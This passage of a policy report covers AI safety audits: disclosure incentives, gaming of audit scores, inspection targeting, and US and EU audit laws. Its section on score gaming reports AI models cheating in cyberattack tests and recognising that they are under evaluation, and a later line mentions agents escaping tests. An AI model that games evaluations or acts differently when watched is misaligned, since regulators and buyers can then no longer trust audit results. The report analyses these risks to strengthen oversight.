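|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
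| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. At the end, only the worst developer is silent, and buyers learn as much from its silence as they would from an audit. Nobody has to force the developers to disclose, but an auditor has to confirm the scores, because otherwise the worst developer could claim a score of 90.

Now suppose an audit costs each developer the equivalent of 25 points. The best developer still gains by disclosing, because 90 minus 25 is 65, which is more than 50. Buyers then rate each of the other four at 40, so the developer with 70 discloses too and ends up with 45. Buyers now rate the remaining three at 30. The developer with 50 would get only 25 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and the process stops. Buyers underrate this developer by 20 points and overrate the worst one by 20.

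The process can also stop if some buyers don't notice when a developer stays silent. Suppose that audits are free again, but half of the buyers never ask whether a developer has had one and treat every silent developer as a 50. When only the developers with 30 and 10 are silent, attentive buyers treat them as 20s and inattentive buyers as 50s, for an average of 35, so the developer with 30 is better off staying silent. Inattentive buyers therefore make silence worthwhile for the worst developers, though good developers still have a reason to disclose.

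This suggests that publishing the names of companies that have not had an audit would be a cheap way to encourage audits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) partly does this, since its survey of companies includes six questions about outside testing before release. The theory predicts that such lists would most affect middling developers. The worst might still choose not to be audited, since an audit would only confirm what attentive buyers already suspect.

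Real developers may not know their score in advance, and safety has more than one measure. A developer might commission an audit of its best feature and publish only that result. Common criteria would make this harder because buyers could see which parts of the audit were missing.

### Improving the score without improving safety

A developer under pressure to publish a good result may find it easier to raise its audit score than to make the system safer. Suppose an AI system's safeguards fail against 50 of 100 kinds of attack. An auditor tests ten kinds, five of which succeed, and the developer blocks those five. When the auditor repeats the same test, the score rises from 50 to 100 percent, but the system resists only 55 of the 100 kinds. A test of ten other kinds would probably find about five that still work.

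The developer in this example may have been entirely honest, but Volkswagen deceived its regulators. After researchers found that its diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests, the company blamed technical problems and recalled cars in the United States to update their software. Californian officials tested the cars again in 2015 and found they still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed the cars to detect official tests only after regulators threatened not to approve its diesel models for the following year. It later pleaded guilty and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Exposure alone had led to a repair that didn't work, and it took the second test and the threat to future sales to make the company tell the truth.

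In April 2025, Meta announced that its model Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version adjusted to be good at conversation. It mentioned this in small print, but many readers assumed that the ranked version was the one they could download. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. The site measures what people like, not safety, but a developer could also enter a specially adjusted version in a safety test and release a different one.

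Meta had also privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. Publishing the best score from many versions exaggerates performance even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

A favourable scoring rule can have a similar effect. After the first face-analysis audit, IBM reported that its new software misclassified 3.5 percent of darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured almost 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers for which its software was at least 99 percent confident. Its figure might have been useful to a customer who planned to ignore less confident answers, but it would have misled most customers.

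Current AI models may themselves exploit a test. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported finding models cheating in all its tests of cyberattack ability. According to Forkast, when GPT-6 Astra reasoned at length, Apollo Research found signs in 41.1 percent of samples that the model recognised it was being tested. A developer's score can therefore be misleading even if the developer did nothing to make it so.

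### Making tests harder to game

Auditors can keep their questions private. Between the two face-analysis audits, the researchers did not give their photographs to any company, so the companies couldn't have trained their software on them. This is harder when an auditor sends questions to a model on the developer's computers. OpenAI says it has offered not to keep any record of some assessors' data. An auditor that can't get such an agreement should assume that its questions are no longer secret and replace them.

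A developer can also hold back some attacks from its own engineers. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra, half of the attacks came from an AI attacker the company had not used to train the model. Separate scores for the familiar and unfamiliar attacks would show how much of an improvement was real. If a model resisted 98 percent of the familiar attacks but only 60 percent of the others, the developer would mostly have taught it to pass the test. An outside auditor should still choose some of the attacks, because a developer might pick unfamiliar ones that are easy to resist.

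The auditor also needs to confirm that customers receive the model it tested. If anyone can download the model, the auditor can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if the file does. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the auditor can repeat some of the test questions through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer, and look for differences in the answers that chance can't explain. Either check could miss a change to the filters around the model, so the auditor needs access to the filters' records too. Without them, it could end up in the same position as the UK institute with GPT-5.5.

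Developers should also have to say how many versions they tested and how often they repeated each test. Readers can discount the best of 27 scores only if they know about the other 26. After a repair, the auditor should try variations on the original attack and a few related tasks. The face-analysis auditors found the large gaps in guessing age only because they tested more than the task on which the companies had already improved.

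These measures make audits more expensive and harder to compare from year to year, since the questions keep changing. Auditors can make results easier to compare by reusing some private questions and replacing the rest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming but also to follow a standard process, so that developers know what auditors expect but not the exact questions.

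### Whether audit costs favour large developers

A $500,000 audit would cost a tenth of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 million, and 0.005 percent for one that takes in $10 billion. Large companies also have lawyers, security staff and written procedures, so they can answer an auditor's questions without taking engineers off their main work. If every developer had to pay for the same audit, some small ones might leave the market, and large ones might support the requirement for that reason.

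Under the unravelling argument, the audit fee could also keep a safe small developer from disclosing its score. The fee might cost a large developer the equivalent of 5 points of safety and a small one the equivalent of 50. A small developer with a score of 90 would then get only 40 by disclosing, so it would do better to stay silent if buyers treated silent developers as 45s. Buyers would then confuse one of the safest developers with the careless ones.

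Brundage and colleagues propose the lowest of their four assurance levels for frontier AI in general and, in the near future, the second level for the companies closest to the state of the art. Most small companies that use AI don't train frontier models, so they would not need this kind of audit. A start-up that builds a scheduling assistant on another company's model could rely on the audit of that model and pay only for tests of what it had added. A narrower certificate such as AIUC-1 might be enough.

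Exempting every small company would be a mistake, because a small team can release a dangerous model. If the model's weights are public, the team can't take them back or stop others from removing the safeguards. The requirements should therefore depend mainly on what a model can do, how many people can use it and what it can control. A company's size is a better guide to how much help it needs with the cost.

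Any threshold will give developers an incentive to stay just below it. If the threshold were based on computing power, for example, a developer might train a model slightly less and improve it by other means. Regulators could reduce this incentive by raising the requirements in steps, and by letting an auditor recommend a deeper audit if a cheap initial test produced worrying results. The initial test would have to catch most dangerous models, because a model that passed it might never get a deeper audit.

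Governments can also do some of the testing themselves. In 2026, the UK institute and CAISI jointly assessed the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the UK institute has tested several other models with public weights. Anyone with enough computing power can test such models, so small developers don't have to pay for all the basic evidence about what their models can do. These tests can't show how a developer handles a security incident or whether its managers listen to warnings. Somebody still has to visit the company to find that out, and a common fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose could pay for visits to smaller developers.

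## How regulators could use audits to decide where to look

Regulators can force a company to act on an audit report, but they rarely have enough staff to examine everything they oversee. Regulatory targeting means choosing which companies or systems to inspect first, based on how much harm an inspection is likely to prevent. Audits could improve this choice by showing inspectors where serious faults are most likely, if the auditors are accurate and the regulator sees their findings.

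### Twenty inspections for a hundred systems

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 AI systems, 10 of which have serious defects, and has enough staff for 20 inspections a year. Assume that an inspection always reveals a serious defect if the system has one. If the regulator chooses systems at random, it will find about 2 of the 10.

Now suppose that every system has had an audit, and the auditors flag 80 percent of the defective systems and 10 percent of the sound ones. They flag 17 systems, 8 defective and 9 sound. The regulator inspects all 17, has three inspections left over, and finds about 8 of the 10 defective systems with the same staff.

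Lenient auditors would remove most of this benefit. If they flag only 20 percent of the defective systems and still flag 10 percent of the sound ones, the regulator has 11 flagged systems to inspect, of which only 2 are defective. It can expect to find about one more defective system by using its other nine inspections on the 89 unflagged systems.

Auditors can also flag too many systems. An auditor who fears blame for missing something might flag 80 percent of the defective systems but also 40 percent of the sound ones. The regulator then has 44 flagged systems and can inspect fewer than half of them.

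| Auditors | Defective systems flagged | Sound systems flagged | Defective systems found by 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | About 2 |
| Accurate | 8 | 9 | About 8 |
| Lenient | 2 | 9 | About 3 |
| Overcautious | 8 | 36 | About 4 |

An overcautious auditor could still rank the faults by severity, so that the regulator knew which of the 44 systems to visit first.

Frontier AI has far fewer than 100 developers. A well-funded regulator could make yearly visits to all six companies that signed the White House accord, but it could not examine every model, safeguard and training run inside them. An audit would mostly help inspectors decide what to look at once they arrived. For example, METR found that a small staff survey supplied much of the evidence for one of Anthropic's safety claims, so an inspector would have good reason to start with the evidence for that claim.

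### Workplace inspections in the United States

The best evidence on the value of targeting comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. Millions of workplaces fall under OSHA and the state agencies that work with it, and fewer than one in a hundred gets an inspection.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied an OSHA programme that had assigned some inspections at random, so the researchers could compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that by chance were not inspected. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. The data covered tens of thousands of workplaces in 28 states, according to the researchers' article in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). Their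 earlier study of random inspections in California had found a 9.4 percent fall in injury rates.

The researchers then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by inspecting the workplaces where it would prevent the most. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The researchers estimated that either approach would have been worth up to $850 million to society over the decade they studied.

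The two approaches differ because some dangerous workplaces don't improve after an inspection, and the same could be true of AI developers. One company might repair its safeguards as soon as an inspector asked about them, while another, with worse safeguards, might argue for two years and change nothing. A regulator could distinguish between them more easily if audit reports recorded how each developer had responded to earlier findings, though a lawsuit might be more effective against the second company than another inspection.

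OSHA tended to inspect workplaces with high recorded injury rates. These records go out of date and partly reflect how honestly each firm reports. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that relying on injury rates alone leads OSHA to inspect many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that comply fully with the rules, and to miss real "wolves", which under-report injuries or expose workers to dangers that have not yet caused serious harm.

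If an AI regulator relied on incident reports, a developer with good monitoring would look worse than a careless one, because it would notice and report more incidents. An auditor could check how each developer detects incidents, which would help the regulator interpret the reports.

The doubling of prevented injuries is an estimate from past data, since OSHA did not try the new method. If it had, employers might have learned what the predictions depended on and changed their records to avoid inspection. But the estimate is large enough that even a smaller real gain would be worthwhile, because better targeting needs no extra inspectors.

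### Factory inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a regulator inspects more often but can't choose where to make the extra visits. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, the Indian state where the earlier experiment had made pollution auditors more honest. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

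The plants that received extra inspections obeyed the pollution rules only slightly more than the others. The researchers suspected that the extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants, because inspectors found fewer extreme polluters during these than during the inspections the regulator chose itself. When the regulator decided where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, but it might make ten visits a year to each of those it expected to be dirtiest.

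Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of how the regulator and the plants behaved. In the model, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure is less certain than the experimental result, because it depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

The officials' judgement was therefore valuable, although they had poor information about how much each plant polluted. The researchers found that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. Honest audits could have supplied some of the missing information, but the old audit system did not produce them.

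The American study suggests that a regulator could double its effect by choosing better where to inspect. The Indian study suggests that doubling the number of inspections may achieve little if they are poorly targeted. Neither study tested audits as the source of information for targeting. The case for using AI audits to target inspections therefore rests on evidence that targeting works and an assumption that AI auditors would be accurate enough to guide it.

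### What data an AI regulator would need

An AI regulator would first need a list of the systems it oversees, with their versions, main uses and rough numbers of users. It would also need audit results in a common format, including those that found no problems, and a record of harmful incidents showing which version was involved in each. Without the number of users, a popular system with a few faults could look worse than a rarely used one that fails constantly.

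The regulator would then have to record what each inspection found, what the company changed and how many incidents followed. Some inspections would need to be random. If the regulator inspected only systems that looked dangerous, it would not learn how many dangerous systems it had missed, and it would struggle to separate the effect of an inspection from the effect of whatever had prompted it.

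AI regulators may struggle to collect enough of this evidence. In the OSHA study, a reduction of 2.4 serious injuries was 9 percent of the total, so a typical workplace would have had about 27 in five years without an inspection. If AI systems instead averaged one recorded serious incident each in five years, and the incidents were independent, a regulator would need about 1,850 inspected systems and 1,850 uninspected ones for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9 percent reduction.

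There might be that many AI tools for screening job applicants or answering customers' questions, but there are far fewer frontier developers. A regulator of frontier AI would have to rely on expert judgement, as the officials in Gujarat did, and on audits detailed enough to inform it. The regulator could also count near misses, such as an AI agent that tried to delete a database but lacked permission. Near misses are more common than disasters, but developers would need a shared definition before anyone could compare their counts.

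### What the law requires

Few laws yet give regulators the findings of an outside audit. The main rules, as of early December 2026, are these:

| Rule | Status | Outside audit | Who receives the findings | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, with enforcement from August 2026 | Outside evaluation for companies that sign the code, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office | Demand information, test the model, restrict it or fine the developer |
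| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required, but developers must disclose any outside evaluation | The public | The attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | No audit findings to send | The attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Required every year | The public, the state's emergency agency and the attorney general | The attorney general can sue |
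| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary, by bodies the state has approved | The state receives yearly reports from the approved bodies | Decide which bodies qualify |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force | Voluntary testing by the government | Federal agencies, and developers where appropriate | No power to block a release |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an outside auditor. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the process or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers could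 use the second exception often.

Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including the outside evaluators' findings. The Commission can ask for more information, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is therefore the best equipped of the authorities in the table to follow up a worrying evaluation with its own inspection.

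The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, some of which need a formal assessment of compliance. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares these rules with two other laws that require outside audits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent tests of high-risk AI systems before anyone uses them.

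In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California.

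California's SB 53 requires frontier model developers to describe any third-party evaluations they have had before a release, as Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains. A company that had none can disclose that. From 2027, the governor's emergency office will publish yearly summaries of reported incidents without naming the companies. These summaries may show which kinds of failure are growing, but buyers and researchers will not be able to tell from them which developer to worry about.

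According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but its amended law does not require audits.

### The Illinois mandate

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explains any departures from it and assesses the developer's internal controls.

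The law requires each company to follow its own published framework, so much of the audit will check whether it did. Like other compliance reviews, this is easier to pass if the company promises little. But the framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company protects model weights and handles risks from models used only by its own staff, so the company cannot leave out the hardest topics altogether.

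During the debate, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers then amended the bill to clarify who could do the work. The final law requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and excludes those with certain conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses its auditor.

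The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted version and a summary. Levi and colleagues write that the company sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and keeps the audit report for as long as the model exists and another five years. Giving regulators the redacted copy makes the audit much less useful for deciding where to look, because the details a company has the best reasons to hide from the public, such as how somebody could steal its model weights, are also those an inspector most needs to see.

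The state does receive other useful information. Developers must identify themselves and name a contact. According to Cooley, they must also send summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A regulator could compare these summaries with the audit and ask about any contradictions.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. An AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least as much as the first penalty, so skipping its first audit might cost a company no more than having a thorough one. The bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more than the penalty.

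### Approving the auditors

California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois by regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will consult working groups on standards, and each approved body will report to the agency and the legislature every year. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing of his bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

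The second, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers on these. A register would let the state remove incompetent auditors, but a broad definition of "audit" could deter outside researchers who test products without the company's permission.

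An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sued over harm from a certified AI system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This presumption is absent from the final summary in the bill's history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Removing it weakened the incentive to be audited, but keeping it could have made it harder for a person injured by a leniently certified system to win compensation.

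Virginia may follow California's approach of licensing AI auditors. Its legislature has asked a state commission to recommend how to do this, and lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027. Licensing would work best combined with Illinois's approach of mandating audits, because a mandate creates demand for audits and a licence can exclude auditors who sell lenient audits.

### Voluntary review by the federal government

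On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that sets up a federal form of targeting. It gave agencies 60 days to create a secret benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

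Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The government may tell developers what it found and work with them to choose which partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get early access. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for releasing a model. If the testers found something alarming, they would have to persuade the developer to fix it.

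President Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he thought it might slow American companies down. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also called it a step in the right direction but worried about how much discretion it gave the NSA's director. A government could, for example, scrutinise a company it was quarrelling with more closely than that company's rivals.

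Whenever officials can choose whom to inspect, they can use that discretion to settle a grudge or do a favour, though in Gujarat it also made inspections more effective. Publishing their criteria for choosing would make abuse easier to spot. The NSA has good reasons to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish how many models it has reviewed and how many met the threshold.

The order covers only cyberattack abilities. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord may tell them about other risks, but those auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so regulators don't receive their reports and can't use them to decide where to look.

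### New York City's hiring-software law

New York City offers the clearest test of an audit mandate for AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion to have it independently audited each year for racial and sex bias. They must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software.

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

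The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its software does. Of two employers using the same software, one could avoid an audit by saying that its managers gave the score less weight. Some employers may have used no such software, and others may have had an audit but hidden the report in an obscure part of their website. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

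Employers also had a financial reason not to publish. The highest penalty is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that continues all year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. Almost all of the published audits reported results better than a common warning level for discrimination. This might mean that the software was fair, but employers with worse results may have decided that their software fell outside the law and so published nothing.

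The warning level is known as the four-fifths rule. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to an interview, the women's success rate is four-fifths of the men's. A lower ratio suggests that the process may be discriminating against women. Local Law 144 requires employers to report this ratio but doesn't require them to act if it is too low.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published by November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies used software to track job applications, though not all of that software falls under the law.

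Many of the audits were also unreliable because the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advanced, giving a satisfactory ratio of 0.84. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women who did not advance, the true ratio would be 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often hide a result below the warning level.

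The city kept no central collection of the audits. Some employers or auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so a regulator who had not saved the first could not tell whether the results had changed. The law also made employers responsible for the audits, though most of them lease the software from another company. Employers and their auditors usually lack access to the training data and internal workings needed for a thorough audit.

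### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York state comptroller, who checks public bodies' spending and performance, published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's public hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the calls never reached the department responsible for the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

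The department checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, how companies published them, and whether the auditors were independent. The department did not use its own formal checklist for its reviews or consult the city's technology office.

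The 32 companies had come from outside researchers' lists of employers with published audits. The department was therefore inspecting employers that had at least tried to comply, and giving little attention to those that had published nothing. An employer with hundreds of vacancies, widely advertised software and no published audit would have been a more promising place to look.

Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. Either way, relying on complaints works poorly here, because rejected applicants seldom know whether software made the decision.

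The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found.

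Illinois has avoided some of New York City's mistakes. It uses revenue and computing power to decide which developers need an audit, so a company can't avoid one by redefining how much its managers rely on the model. It puts the duty on the developer and requires that the state get a copy of each report. But the test is whether a company has "substantially" complied, a word that will mean little until the attorney general or a court explains it.

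### Whether audits should be compulsory

The main argument for a mandate is that careless developers are the least likely to volunteer for audits. This matters even more for regulators than for customers. Suppose that in the earlier example only 50 of the 100 systems had been audited, and only one of the 10 defective systems was among them. Even with accurate auditors, the regulator would do best to ignore their flags and start with the unaudited systems. Its 20 inspections would then find only three or four of the defective systems, compared with eight if every system had been audited.

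A mandate also prevents a developer from gaining an advantage by skipping the expense of an audit. It gives regulators information about the whole industry, so they can see whether a fault is limited to one company or common to all of them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stronger mandate in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

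David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control, for example by protecting established companies from new competitors. Anthropic already has METR staff working inside the company, so it would have less to do to comply with a rule requiring such evaluators than a rival that has none. Companies that help write a rule can also base it on what they already do.

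The charge is weaker against a mandate that exempts small companies, as the Illinois law does with its $500 million threshold. Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a large concession to make for an advantage over competitors. A company can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule, so lawmakers would do better to ask whom the rule covers, what it costs and who chooses the auditors. Sacks's objection would be stronger if developers still chose their auditors, because the largest companies would be the most valuable clients and might get the gentlest audits.

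Other critics think mandates are premature. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the free-market think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against fixing particular tests in law. It is less persuasive against the Illinois mandate, which makes developers follow frameworks that they can revise, though that flexibility may also mean that the audit requires too little.

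Some also object to different rules in every state on practical grounds. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, and some people involved in the Illinois debate feared the audit requirement would break up the approach Illinois shared with two other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states' laws still share most of their definitions and thresholds. Other states could accept an Illinois audit as evidence, so that a developer wouldn't have to pay for several audits.

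A harder problem is that companies may become less candid once a regulator can read the audit report. Cooley warns developers that these reports could become "roadmaps for regulators", and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. But regulators need the reports to show them where to look. If a developer's lawyers arrange a private audit first and the developer fixes the faults found, the public still benefits. If the developer instead leaves a fault in place and steers the official auditor away from it, the mandate will have made the official report less informative.

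Regulators could reduce this incentive by promising lower penalties for faults that a developer discloses and repairs promptly, and higher penalties for faults it conceals. They would need to keep this promise consistently, because developers would disclose less if they saw another company punished for being candid.

### When audits replace inspections

A regulator that receives many clean audit reports may decide it no longer needs to do its own inspections. Politicians could reach the same conclusion when they set its budget. The auditors would then be making decisions for the regulator, much as Boeing's employees did for the US aviation regulator before the 737 MAX crashes.

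New York City's experience suggests that this can happen without anyone planning it. The department had the published audits and accepted almost all of them, although the comptroller's staff found many possible faults in the same set. A report with an auditor's name and a table of results looks reassuring, particularly to an official who lacks the time or training to question it.

Using audits for targeting can also make them less accurate. If a flag leads to an inspection, developers have more reason to choose an auditor who rarely raises flags. The accurate auditors in the first example could gradually turn into the lenient ones. The regulator would then receive fewer warnings and might assume that AI systems had become safer.

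To guard against this, a regulator can inspect some systems that passed their audits. Suppose auditors are accurate, and the regulator spends 16 of its 20 inspections on the 17 flagged systems and the other four on unflagged systems chosen at random. It would still expect to find between seven and eight of the defective systems, only slightly fewer than if it had not taken this precaution. Every developer would also face some chance of an inspection, even if its auditor was friendly.

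In a single year, these four inspections would have about a one in three chance of finding a defective system that auditors had cleared if the auditors were lenient, and about a one in ten chance if they were accurate. The regulator would need several years of results, or more random inspections, to tell lenient auditors from accurate ones. It could learn faster by comparing audits with incident reports. If several systems with clean audits from the same firm caused serious incidents, the regulator would have good reason to examine that firm's other work.

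The regulator also needs to see full reports, which Brundage and colleagues would allow in some cases, and to be able to question the findings. An official reading a redacted report may not know whether a blacked-out page contains a trade secret or the most serious finding.

None of the three American state laws appears to create a team of inspectors to follow up on these reports. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois system as one of disclosures, audits and lawsuits by the attorney general. The state's emergency agency can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, and it could spend some of that money on staff who understand AI evaluations. Even two or three such people could read every report from the few developers the law covers, ask the auditors how they reached their conclusions, and tell the attorney general which answers were unconvincing.

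## What audits can and cannot do about public concern

Many people worry about AI and want someone other than its developers to check it, but most people will never read an audit report. Audits can help with this concern only if they cover what people worry about and people understand what the results mean.

### What Americans fear

About half of US adults say they are more concerned than excited about AI, according to Park's (2026) Pew Research Center report, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. TechSpot's *Pew survey* gives the figure as 52 percent.

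Jobs are a large part of public concern about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Fewer people worry about their own work. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, 41 percent of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI.

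Opinions of AI have worsened fastest among young adults. Gallup reports that 47 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in 2024. Familiarity with AI rose over the same period, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain the change.

People also have more specific worries, including some about safety and security. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults about AI in medicine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI doing tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. About half thought AI would make patients' health information less secure.

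Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that a larger share than before thought AI was moving too fast. The shares who expected it to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years rose sharply.

This survey followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents and an autumn of public warnings from people in the industry, but it can't show that these caused the change. Quinnipiac had already found views souring in March, and agents escaping from tests have little to do with the environment or schools. The margin of error was only 1.5 percentage points, but Park's *Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 3 percent, counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later left it. Pew can adjust for respondents' ages, but it is harder to adjust for any tendency of people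 who dislike technology to avoid surveys.

### Whom they want to check it

Gallup surveyed Americans between 25 April and 5 May 2025 and found that 97 percent wanted rules for AI safety and security. They disagreed about who should write them. 54 percent chose the US government, 53 percent wanted companies to agree on shared rules, and only 16 percent would let each company write its own. They agreed more about testing, with 72 percent saying independent experts should run safety tests before release.

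Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published on 13 July, reports even stronger support in a newer survey of 1,690 adults, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. In that survey, 89 percent supported making AI companies submit their most powerful systems to outside, independent reviewers before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

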